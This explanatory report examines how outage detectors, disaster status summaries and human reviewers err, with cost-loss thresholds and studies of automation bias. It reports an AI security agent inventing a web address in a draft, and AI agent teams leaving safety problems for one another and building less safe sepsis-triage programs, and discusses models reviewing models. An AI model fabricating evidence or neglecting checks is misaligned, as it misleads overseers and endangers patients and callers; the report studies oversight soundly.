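Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were related. He said this within days of the failures, so he may have meant only that investigators had not yet found a link. The separate faults are better evidence that the outages were unrelated, since a bug in a bank's hardware would not make two routers incompatible. But the companies themselves gave most of the explanations, and some smaller outages still had no public cause.

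Free Press Journal's *Tech Outages* reports that federal officials dismissed rumours that AI had caused the air traffic failure. None of the causes stated in the table involves AI. But a term like "software bug" does not show whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, so it leaves open whether AI contributed indirectly.

Estimates of the size of individual outages also varied. For the Microsoft outage, NDTV Profit reported 74 affected countries and Protos reported more than 90 countries and territories. Downdetector's report counts ranged from 130,000 at the peak to 7.4 million over the whole outage. These figures could all be accurate because they count different things over different periods, but none is the number of people who lost service.

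The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on the day of a nationwide ground stop, while Hindustan Times reported more than 2,000. The FAA added that the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that the air traffic control network had not failed completely. The instability affected 17 of the 22 main control centres, and some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working.

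The FAA's explanation developed over more than two weeks. On the day of the failure, its contractor L3Harris blocked two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, and the network stabilised. This was good evidence that the flood of messages came from those sites, but it did not show why. Two days later, officials still had no root cause. At the end of November, L3Harris named the incompatible routers as the cause. L3Harris had installed the equipment, so it had an interest in the answer, and it did not explain why 68 devices of the same model had been running without causing a similar failure.

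## Which errors do most harm in an emergency

The outages of November 2026 seem to have had separate causes. But in a storm, fire, flood, blackout or conflict, many failures usually share a cause, and that cause often damages the monitoring too. Errors therefore become more likely when people most need correct information.

### How a disaster changes the problem

| What changes | Detection | Forecasting | Status summaries |
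|---|---|---|---|
| Many faults share one cause | Thousands of alarms arrive together and can bury an unrelated fault | Separate forecasts for each site understate the risk to a whole area | The disaster gets the blame for every failure |
| Power and telemetry fail together | A silent site may be off air or merely unmeasured | The model lacks recent readings | Old counts look current |
| Traffic surges | Heavy use triggers false alarms, or offsets a loss in the totals | Demand exceeds anything in past data | A network that is "up" may be too busy to use |
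| People move | Traffic drops in an evacuated town whose network still works | Past use no longer shows where customers are | Counts based on home addresses put customers in the wrong place |
| Conditions fall outside the training data | Almost everything looks unusual, so scores no longer help engineers choose | Few past events resemble this one | A language model may supply a familiar cause |

Outage forecasts can be accurate for each site and still miss the risk of many sites failing together from a shared cause. Suppose ten masts cover a valley and each has a 10% chance of failing tomorrow. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If they fail only when a shared power line fails, the chance is one in ten. A 10% forecast for each mast is well calibrated in both cases.

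Backup routes can have the same weakness. When Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, their data centres switched to backup supplies, but traffic at four large internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another, still fell by 33–70%, according to *SPARC* (2026). Moving traffic to another exchange helps only if that exchange doesn't depend on the same failing grid. The blackout also drew attention away from a separate power failure inside a major data centre. According to Hohlfeld in *When the Lights Went Out*, that failure disrupted global routing even more than the blackout did, and nobody had previously reported it.

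Batteries delay the loss of mobile service, so an early report that most people still have service can be correct and still mislead. In Portugal, batteries keep a mast running for two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal readings from phones to trace the loss of service after the grid collapsed at 11:33 Portuguese time. Two hours after the collapse, just over 10% of mobile users had no service. By 19:30 almost 70% of Vodafone's customers had none, while the operator MEO, which had more batteries, peaked at about 16%.

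A model forecasting the evening's losses would have needed the battery life of each site and some idea of whether fuel would arrive. Fuel did not arrive in many places. Beck Peccoz (2025) explains in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* that petrol stations had closed and traffic jams had blocked the roads, so tankers could not refill the generators.

Disasters also change who takes measurements. *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025) reports that during the 2024 floods in southern Brazil, the number of people testing their internet connection peaked 63% above the busiest day of the baseline period. But the number of schools running tests fell from 4,149 in a week of April to 3,182 in a week of May, possibly because some had no connection. An average of the remaining results would have left out the places with no service.

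In a conflict, a deliberate shutdown can leave routes in place, as happened in Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. International traffic fell by about 90% in the June 2025 shutdown, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026).

### What officials could see during Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on 26 September 2024 and devastated western North Carolina the next day. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, tracked the damage through its Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restoration of Cell Phone Services*, operators must report the state of their networks to the FCC in a disaster, and the FCC passes the information to officials and the public.

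A model that summarised a disaster would probably take these same reports as input, although the accounts of Helene do not attribute any of them to machine learning.

The middle column below shows what officials sent or published. The right-hand column comes mostly from later accounts: the North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025), an article by state emergency communications coordinator Greg Hauser in Domestic Preparedness' *Bridging Communication Gaps*, and CBS News' *Why some people in Hurricane Helene's path didn't get emergency alerts*.

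| Time | Official picture | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September, 6:15am | Buncombe County sends an evacuation order to phones | One resident's phone showed it at 1pm, after a landslide |
| 27 September, 9am | DIRS shows one 911 centre down in the whole disaster area | Centres in the affected region got 20,400 calls that day, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier |
| 28 September, 9am | 12.1% of mobile sites are out | 17 North Carolina 911 centres could not receive calls that day |
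| 29 September, 9am | 9.1% of sites are out, and DIRS lists one affected 911 centre in North Carolina | Operators reported a complete loss of mobile service in 11 of the state's counties |
| 1 October, 9am | 21.7% of sites are out, "up from 9.1%" | The number of sites out had fallen by almost half since 29 September |

On the first morning, the snapshot accurately showed what operators had filed, but it soon went out of date. It led to the Communications Daily headline *Hurricane Helene Mostly Spares Emergency 911* (2024).

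Two days later the list of 911 centres was clearly incomplete. The only North Carolina centre on it, in Yancey County, was working but could not automatically locate callers. Madison County's centre was not listed, although the 911 Board reports that it could not receive calls for nearly a month. By 1 October DIRS listed eight affected centres in the state, including Madison's. An automated summary of the 29 September list would have repeated the omission, and checking the summary against that list would not have revealed it.

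Call counts were also easy to misread. The region's 911 calls fell from 20,400 on 27 September to 5,560 on 29 September, only 36% more than a year earlier. A detector could have treated this as a return to normal. Fewer people must have needed help once the storm had passed, but people without a signal could not call, so the loss of service partly offset the surge in need in the total.

Staff at the state's 911 operations centre could see when a local centre lost its connection, and they phoned that centre to check whether calls were arriving. They then redirected calls to other centres, some more than 200 miles away. The Board concludes that no 911 call went unanswered "as long as the caller could get a dial tone". AT&T's *An Update on Keeping Communities Connected After Hurricane Helene* reports that the 911 network "continued to work". Both statements describe the core of the system and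 leave out people who had no signal, as did Telstra's 2025 finding that it had missed no calls.

Early death counts were also low. Officials knew of at least three deaths by 29 September, but the final toll was at least 107, according to McChrystal Group's *Hurricane Helene After Action Review*. Search teams needed time to find victims, and the communications blackout probably added to the delay.

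### What the FCC's reports leave out

The reports give figures for every county, but the totals hide severe local outages. On 29 September, 3,432 of 37,852 mobile sites were out, or 9.1%, according to the FCC's *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024). The total included 14,086 sites in Florida, where only 1% were out. In North Carolina, 66% of sites were out, and in Avery County, 95% were.

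The apparent jump to 21.7% on 1 October came from a change in what the FCC counted. It had stopped requiring reports from most counties in Florida and some in Georgia, where networks had largely recovered. Even so, the tables in that day's FCC report add up to 1,889 of 13,038 sites out, or 14.5%. The published 21.7% matches a plain average of the six states' percentages, which gives Florida's one remaining county, with 30 sites, as much weight as South Carolina, with 7,511. Across the counties that appear in both reports, the share of sites out fell from about 24% to 14.5%.

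Randall's *Helene causes widespread wireless disruptions in multiple states* repeated the error, reporting that more than a fifth of sites were out. 9to5Mac's *Hurricane Helene takes out 370 cell towers; 103 on backup power* understated the damage. It gave 370 as the number out in North Carolina, although the FCC counted 1,034 on 29 September and 707 on 1 October. The 370 figure probably covers only sites that had lost power. A language model could make either mistake, and a reviewer would have to add up the county tables to find Randall's.

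DIRS also counts equipment rather than people who can make a call. The FCC warns that the number of sites out may not match the loss of service, because neighbouring sites overlap and operators bring in temporary masts. The count can therefore make an outage look worse than it is, but it can also make one look less serious. Operators reported a total loss of service in 11 counties on a day when the FCC's list showed some working sites in every county in the state. This may be because the two reports describe different hours or, as Hauser suggests, because masts depend on central offices, the buildings that connect them to the rest of the network. Hauser would rather officials asked how many central offices had failed.

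The public reports have no figures for failed emergency calls, overloaded masts or changes after 9am. They do include the number of sites running on backup power, which deserves more attention than it gets. North Carolina had 111 of these sites on 29 September, and each could go off air when its fuel or battery ran out.

### A ranking of the errors

The following ranking is a judgement, unsupported by any count of injuries. It is based on how urgently people need the service, whether they can notice the error themselves, and whether they have another way to get help.

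| Rank | Error | Why it ranks here | When the rank would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed loss of emergency calling | Callers may have minutes, and nobody has told them to try another phone or go for help | Lower if phones reliably switch to another network |
| 2 | False report that service is restored | Crews leave, and officials may close temporary services | First if it shuts down the only backup |
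| 3 | Wrong area | Help goes to one place while another gets neither help nor a warning | Lower if the two areas are close and share crews |
| 4 | Late alarm | It does the harm of a missed fault, but only until it arrives | First if it concerns emergency calls; near last if everyone already knows |
| 5 | Wrong cause | It delays repairs, but people can often protect themselves without knowing the cause | Higher if the repair or the public advice depends on it |
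| 6 | False alarm | It usually costs one check | Higher if it starts an evacuation or if engineers have too many alarms to check |

Failing to detect a loss of emergency calling ranks as the most harmful error, largely because people can often call another way if someone tells them to. During the Iberian blackout, Portugal's emergency number was hard to reach from fixed lines but still worked where at least one mobile network was available, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). A warning could have prompted people with dead landlines to try their mobile phones.

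A false report that service is restored can do more damage than no report, because it gives people a reason to dismiss later complaints. The mistake is also easy to make. A phone may show a connection to a mast that has power while equipment farther along the path has failed, as a telecoms engineer explained to Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Service can also return at lower speeds. In the Brazilian cities hardest hit by the floods, the median mobile speed fell from 119.5 to 101.2 megabits per second during the worst of the flood, then to 69.5 during the recovery, according to *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025). Most people could still have made a call at that speed, so whether service was "restored" depended on what they needed it for.

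Estimates of when service will return cause similar problems. After Storm Kristin struck Portugal, the regulator Anacom first expected repairs to take "a few more days" than after the blackout. It later warned that fixed-line problems might last until mid-June, as Lisboeta's *Restoration of communications 'remains complex'* reports.

The harm from misidentifying the cause differed between the two disasters. Early reports blamed the Iberian blackout on a fire in south-west France, but the fire was unrelated, according to Lisboa Secreta (2025). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), later traced the blackout to excess voltage and a cascade of power stations disconnecting. Whatever the cause, people without electricity needed to save their phone batteries and find a radio, so the mistake probably did them little harm.

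On 29 September, 493 mobile sites in North Carolina were out because they had no power, and 509 because they had lost their connection to the rest of the network. The two groups needed different crews. A fuel delivery could restore a site without power, but not one with a cut fibre. Dispatchers relying on a model that labelled every outage a "storm power failure" would have sent fuel to the 509 disconnected sites too, where it would not have helped.

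### When a small chance is enough to act

The cost-loss rule turns a ranking like this into a decision. Suppose acting costs C whether or not there is a fault, and acting in time avoids a loss of L if there is one. With a probability p of a fault, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when C < pL, or

p > C ÷ L

If a check takes 2 hours and the avoidable loss is 200 hours, engineers should check whenever the probability of that loss is above 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. The same calculation works with money or any other unit, as long as both figures use it.

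By this rule, very little evidence is enough to justify checking whether emergency calls are failing. A few test calls take minutes, while a missed failure could lead to deaths. Even alarms that are right only 4% of the time, like those from the hypothetical detector on a network with rare faults, would be worth checking. A single customer report would probably be worth checking too.

The same figures lead to a much stricter standard for announcing that service is restored. Here the cautious action is to delay the announcement and keep testing. If the delay does 2 units of harm and a false announcement would do 200, officials should keep testing until they are at least 99% sure that no failure remains.

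One failed test call is enough to justify a closer look, but a few successful ones prove little, as in the Telstra outage. If 1% of calls are failing, engineers need 299 random test calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fail, or 29 if 10% are failing. The test calls also have to come from the affected places and from several phone models, because the model affected which calls got through in the Optus outage.

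The rule needs roughly calibrated probabilities, and a model's probabilities are least likely to be calibrated in a disaster. People may also disagree about how to put a number on a death, but a wide range of values can lead to the same decision. For example, if the cost of checking is 2, a 5% chance is worth checking whenever the avoidable loss is above 40.

When staff are short, checking one alarm also takes more time away from others. If 400 alarms arrive in an hour and engineers can check only 40, they should start with those where pL is largest. This may mean checking an uncertain report about emergency calls before a confirmed fault in a video service. One responder to Helene told the McChrystal Group that a "hyper-focus on complete, verified data" had made a staff shortage at regional centres much worse. Officials can send a generator to a valley that has lost contact before they know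 exactly how many masts are down there.

### Do false warnings make people ignore real ones?

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and people may stop responding to them. This is a serious objection to a low threshold if the alarms reach the public. In Carnation, a US town where a dam siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that at the next siren, "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real".

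An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn supports the objection, though the effect was moderate. Participants decided whether to follow advice to salt roads before a frost. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less virtual money, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The two groups' false alarm rates were close, at 68% and 64% of recommendations.

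Studies of real warnings are less consistent. Some found that people who had experienced many false alarms were less likely to shelter from tornadoes, while others found no clear effect for hurricanes or tornadoes. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found mixed results. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so forecasters already accept low precision when the danger is great. Almost all of this evidence concerns weather. Responding to a notice that emergency calls may be failing takes much less effort than obeying an order to leave home, so people may tolerate more false alarms before they lose patience.

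The cost-loss rule can include the damage to trust. If a false public warning also costs F in weaker responses to later ones, it is worth warning people when

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

With C = 2, L = 200 and F = 8, the threshold rises from 1% to about 5%. F does not apply to a test call that nobody outside the operations centre hears about, so the threshold for that call can stay at 1%. Between 1% and about 5%, engineers should check, but they need not tell the public yet.

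Wording can reduce the loss of trust from false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports LeClerc and Joslyn's finding that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that gave a probability. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends explaining afterwards why a warning proved false, partly because people often confuse a false alarm with a near miss. For example, if an operator warns that 911 calls may fail and engineers repair the fault before anyone needs to call, customers will not know the warning was right unless someone tells them.

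## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

In human review, a named person checks an AI output against evidence, and can reject it, before anyone uses it. This review does not always make the result more reliable, although operators often present it as the safeguard for AI outputs.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 diagnoses and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones leaves 10 wrong diagnoses in use and throws away 4 good ones, so the errors fall from 20 to 14. If the reviewer rejects only a tenth of the wrong ones, the total rises to 22, which is worse than no review. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

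e × c > (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and r is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. When 20% of outputs are wrong, c has to be more than 4 times r. When only 2% are wrong, it has to be more than 49 times r. Review of a very accurate system can still be worthwhile if one wrong output does far more harm than several needless rejections.

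### Automation bias, alarm fatigue and rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms, which also fit network operations. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example by sending a crew to a switch that a model has identified as the cause of a fault, although the switch's readings are healthy. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them, and someone who reviews only what the system flags cannot correct this.

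Alarm fatigue means that people respond less often, or less carefully, after many false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises experiments in which people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of its alarms. If engineers cannot tell real alarms from false ones and respond to only a quarter of all alarms, they miss three quarters of the real faults. Alarm fatigue may also help explain why engineers at Optus attributed two alarms to planned work.

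People also get worse at finding things that rarely appear. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which people were worse at detecting fraudulent emails when 99% of the messages were harmless. Reviewers of the hypothetical detector monitoring 13,000 services would face similar odds, because about 99% of its alarms were false.

The same engineer can suffer from both automation bias and alarm fatigue, ignoring bare alarms while trusting a well-written diagnosis.

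### The work of checking 374 alarms a day

That detector raises about 374 false alarms a day. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing them takes 1,870 minutes, or about 31 hours, every day. The table is based on a reviewer who spends six hours of each shift on checks and works five shifts a week, with no allowance for holidays or sick leave.

| Minutes per check | Hours of work a day | Full-time reviewers needed |
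|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 8 |
| 10 | 62 | 15 |
| 20 | 125 | 30 |

Reviewing an alert probably takes more than five minutes. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that security analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that there is no standard way to measure this effort, and that most industry figures record elapsed time instead of work. It estimates that the first look at an alert takes a fifth of the effort, analysis takes half, and writing up takes the rest, so a quick look is not a full check.

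Alarms also arrive in bursts. If half of the day's alarms came during one hour of a storm, checking them would take more than 15 hours of work, and a team sized for the daily average would fall far behind.

One reviewer could check 72 alarms a day, or about 19% of the total. A reviewer who chose alarms at random would check, on average, fewer than one of the 4.5 real alarms that the detector raises each day.

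Random samples are more useful for auditing reviewers, but they can mislead in that use too. Suppose a tired reviewer dismisses every alarm, including the real ones, and a supervisor rechecks 60 of that day's dismissals. Nearly half the time, the sample would contain no real fault, so the reviewer would appear to have made no mistakes.

Sampling unflagged checks is not a practical way for reviewers to find faults that the detector missed. The detector makes 3.7 million checks a day and misses about one fault every two days. If each missed fault showed up in a single check, a reviewer who re-examined 100 unflagged checks a day would need about 200 years to find one.

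Grouping related flags can save more review time than hiring more reviewers can add. If grouping flags by hour cut the 374 false alarms to about 31, reviewers would need about three hours a day to check those and the real alarms, at five minutes each.

### Experiments with analysts and network engineers

Much of the closest evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts sort alarms about possible cyberattacks. Like network engineers, they deal with frequent false alarms and scattered telemetry. But attackers try to hide, so analysts may miss attacks more often than engineers miss outages.

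In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested ten junior analysts at a commercial security centre. Each analyst judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200, of which 22 came from attacks the researchers planted. Five worked in their own way, and the other five followed a process for collecting evidence on whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, how the affected machine behaved, and whether an attack had succeeded.

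A senior analyst's verdicts on 50 of the alerts served as the ground truth. Analysts working in their own way escalated 66% of the alerts that mattered, and those following the process escalated 89%. Both groups dismissed about 95% of the rest. The process therefore helped analysts find more real problems without escalating more false alarms.

The experiment was small, and the researchers gave the process to the first five recruits and not the next five, instead of assigning people at random. The senior analyst who supplied the ground truth had also helped design the process. Even so, it is sobering that trained analysts working in their usual way missed about a third of the important alerts.

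Layman and Roden studied the effect of false alarms by giving 52 volunteers, mostly students and IT staff, simulated alarms about suspicious logins. 50% of the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other.

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. People in that group caught an average of 69% of real alarms, compared with 78% in the other group, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Among the alarms people escalated, the median share that were real was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of that difference arose because the first group had fewer real alarms to find. Even if both groups had judged individual alarms equally well, the share would have fallen to about 39%.

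Neither experiment included a written AI verdict. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an AI agent in live use at a university's security centre. The agent looked up evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst decided what to file. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets. The table is derived from the paper's published counts.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept it | Analyst changed it |
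|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 to benign, 2 to malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 7 to benign, 1 to uncertain |

The analysts caught errors in the agent's drafts. One asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the agent had invented it. In another case, the agent reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference notes mentioned that malware. The analysts relied on local knowledge for many of their changes to "benign". Fifteen changes involved the same harmless tool, which students at the university often ran on their own devices.

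But analysts made the agent's verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on 2, and they kept every "benign" verdict. Those benign verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless, but any attack the agent missed would be among them. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unknown how many errors the analysts missed.

Analysts also filed 35 drafts word for word. On 26 tickets, they deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain, so anyone who read only the filed report would not have known about the uncertainty.

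Banstola and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the agent blindly. That seems fair for these analysts, who had worked there for at least six months, chose when to use the agent, and knew it was experimental. Analysts may become less careful once managers approve a tool and expect faster work.

There is less direct evidence from network engineers. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a large temporary network for a trade show in Tokyo. The engineers rated only 389 of its 4,007 replies, and they rated 68% of those as helpful. These ratings do not measure how many errors the engineers noticed, but they suggest that an operator relying on users' ratings to find errors would get no feedback on most answers.

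### How far evidence from other fields applies

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

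The effect may differ in size for networks, because an engineer who doubts a diagnosis can usually run another command, while the radiologists had to judge the image in front of them. The cause is probably the same, though, since engineers can also come to trust a diagnostic agent after a run of easy, correct answers, before it makes a mistake.

In a military experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had an estimated 8% chance of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar pattern across studies, with automation bias weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work and stronger when online workers judged subjects they knew little about.

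Experiments on the public therefore probably exaggerate the risk for experienced engineers. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise is not a reliable safeguard. Access to evidence may matter as much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so an engineer with the telemetry open is probably a better reviewer than a manager who sees only the finished summary.

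### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways to explain an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 54 |
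| Short written reason | 71% | 63 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 71 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 78 |

Trust and accuracy rose together, but the scores do not show whether people trusted right recommendations more than wrong ones, and every group received an explanation. The study was small, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, and the medical review found that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

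An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to test. If the explanation is "This alert would be low priority if the address were not on a threat list," an analyst can check the list. A fluent explanation may only make the verdict sound more convincing. For example, the troubleshooting agent SADE gave well-reasoned accounts of faults in healthy networks.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reports that a misleading confidence display increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490. This evidence is weaker than it may appear because the study was a simulation with no human analysts. It used a fixed rule instead, which escalated alerts that scored at least 0.5 ordinarily and at least 0.7 when the display was supposed to cause too much trust.

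In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, the direction of the result was certain in advance, because raising the threshold on the same scores can't reduce misses. With a different detection model, misses rose only from 27,400 to 27,509. Their proposed display did far better, but mostly because its threshold was only 0.09, which they calculated by assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The simulation supports setting thresholds according to how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it includes no test of how people read confidence scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test that on 40 people.

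### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A set process for collecting evidence | One small experiment with working analysts | Takes training |
| Raw data beside the output | One field study and one experiment with managers | Real data can support a wrong conclusion |
| Planted test cases | Good for measuring reviewers, weaker for improving them | A test could trigger a real response |
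| Ranking alarms | Good for saving time | Can hide real faults |
| Protecting the right to reject | Indirect | Slows the work |
| Recording a judgement first | Indirect | Loses most of the time saved by AI |
| Rotating reviewers | Weak | Loses local knowledge |

At first, analysts in the university study hardly used the agent because it reported its lookups only in text. Banstola and colleagues then attached screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not invent. Analysts used the agent on 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four, although other changes may have contributed to the increase. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but the reviewer still has to check whether it was relevant and what the agent failed to look up.

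Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Neither group was consistently more accurate. The chatbot made the work feel easier and sped up simple tasks, but these benefits shrank as tasks became more complex. Operators should therefore keep the charts when they add a chatbot.

Engineers can insert known faults, or wrong AI diagnoses, among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes this method for measuring security centres, and Kersten and colleagues used its tool to plant their attacks. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The operator should therefore combine results over several months.

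Planting cases may also keep reviewers in practice. Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which people trained on sets of alarms where 52% were real later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on sets where 12% were real. The operator must remove every planted case before it reaches a repair crew or the public.

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) tested three ranking methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already labelled. They grouped similar alerts and examined the 32 groups each method ranked highest. At most 4% of the alerts in those groups were harmless, so all three methods would have saved analysts time. But the methods chose almost entirely different groups, and two of the methods had no groups in common. A team using only one ranking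 would therefore have put many real threats further down its list. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also checking some alarms from a second ranking and a few chosen at random.

These results also depend on the analysts' labels. The monitoring software's own classification of each alert predicted the analysts' verdict almost perfectly. The classification may be very good, but analysts may also tend to agree with it, in which case the labels used as ground truth reflect automation bias.

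Rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. Pairing a single "approve" button with a long rejection form encourages the same behaviour, as does setting a target for tickets closed per hour.

Reviewers also need more choices than yes or no. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists five for air traffic control: accepting a recommendation, overriding it, changing it, asking someone else to verify it, and temporarily switching off an AI function. A network engineer could use the same options, for example by removing an unconfirmed cause from a summary and approving the rest.

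If reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, the two judgements stay independent. Suppose an engineer and a model each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong on only 4% of questions, and every other error will show up as a disagreement. If the engineer sees the model's answer first and adopts it, the model's errors will no longer show up this way. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept advice, as a way to reduce overreliance. Judging first requires a full manual investigation, so operators should probably reserve it for outputs that would do the most harm if wrong, such as a report that emergency calls work.

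Rotating reviewers may reduce tiredness, but it may do little about their growing trust in the AI. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that overreliance grew even during brief use, as well as over a longer period. New reviewers also lack the local knowledge that let the university's analysts recognise the students' harmless tool. Operators that rotate staff should therefore do so within a team that knows the network.

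Pilots interviewed for the same paper said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Network engineers may well feel the same, so if an operator requires them to check everything, they could end up checking very little of it carefully.

### Can another model do the review?

A second model can check far more alarms than a person, without fatigue. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates security alerts caught 97% of real incidents and rejected 73% of false alarms. The paper lists 85–90% and 70–80%, respectively, for human analysts, but those figures come from general operational data, not the same test.

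If the agent performed equally well on the 374 false alarms, it would pass about 100 of them to engineers, along with nearly all of the 4.5 real ones. At five minutes per alarm, the engineers would spend almost nine hours on review instead of 31. But about 96% of the alarms they reviewed would still be false, so they would still be looking for rare faults.

A model is less convincing than a human as the final check on another model's output. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, and then their agreement adds little evidence that the output is correct. Adding reviewers can also weaken each one's sense of responsibility, as *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found in teams of AI agents.

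In one test, AI agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching nearly every case against a limit on cost. A single agent usually built a safer program than a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

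Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they found a problem outside their own part, they often left it for another agent. Review by several people can also fail, as it did at Nokia before the Optus outage.

Across the models tested, naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager added about 15 points on its own, and the two together added about 32.

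All the models came from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, so the tests did not include review by another company's model. The tasks were in software and consulting. The results still support making one reviewer responsible for the whole status summary when an operator links several agents together, rather than having each agent approve its own part. If that reviewer is a model, the operator should test it with planted errors too, including towns left out of the summary.

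## What to check before an output informs a public or official decision

The one responsible reviewer also needs to know what to check and what record to keep. Engineers from Huawei, Swisscom and Deutsche Telekom have drafted a workflow for this at the IETF. *An Experiment* (Riccobene, Graf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from the first alarm about a suspected fault to an improved detector.

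### The review workflow drafted at the IETF

The workflow is a loop. A detector reports a suspected problem, a validator decides whether it is real, and engineers study it after the repair and improve the detector. The problem has a recorded state at each step. The examples in the table are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasted | A service will probably suffer soon | Errors on a fibre link rise every day |
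| Potential | Something is unusual, but its effect on customers is unknown | Traffic from one town halves |
| Confirmed | The validator has found a real problem | Test calls from the town fail |
| Discarded | The validator has found no evidence of a problem | The town's counter had stopped reporting |
| Analysed | Engineers examine how well the detector did | The alarm came 20 minutes late |
| Adjusted | Engineers have changed the detector | It now checks the town more often |

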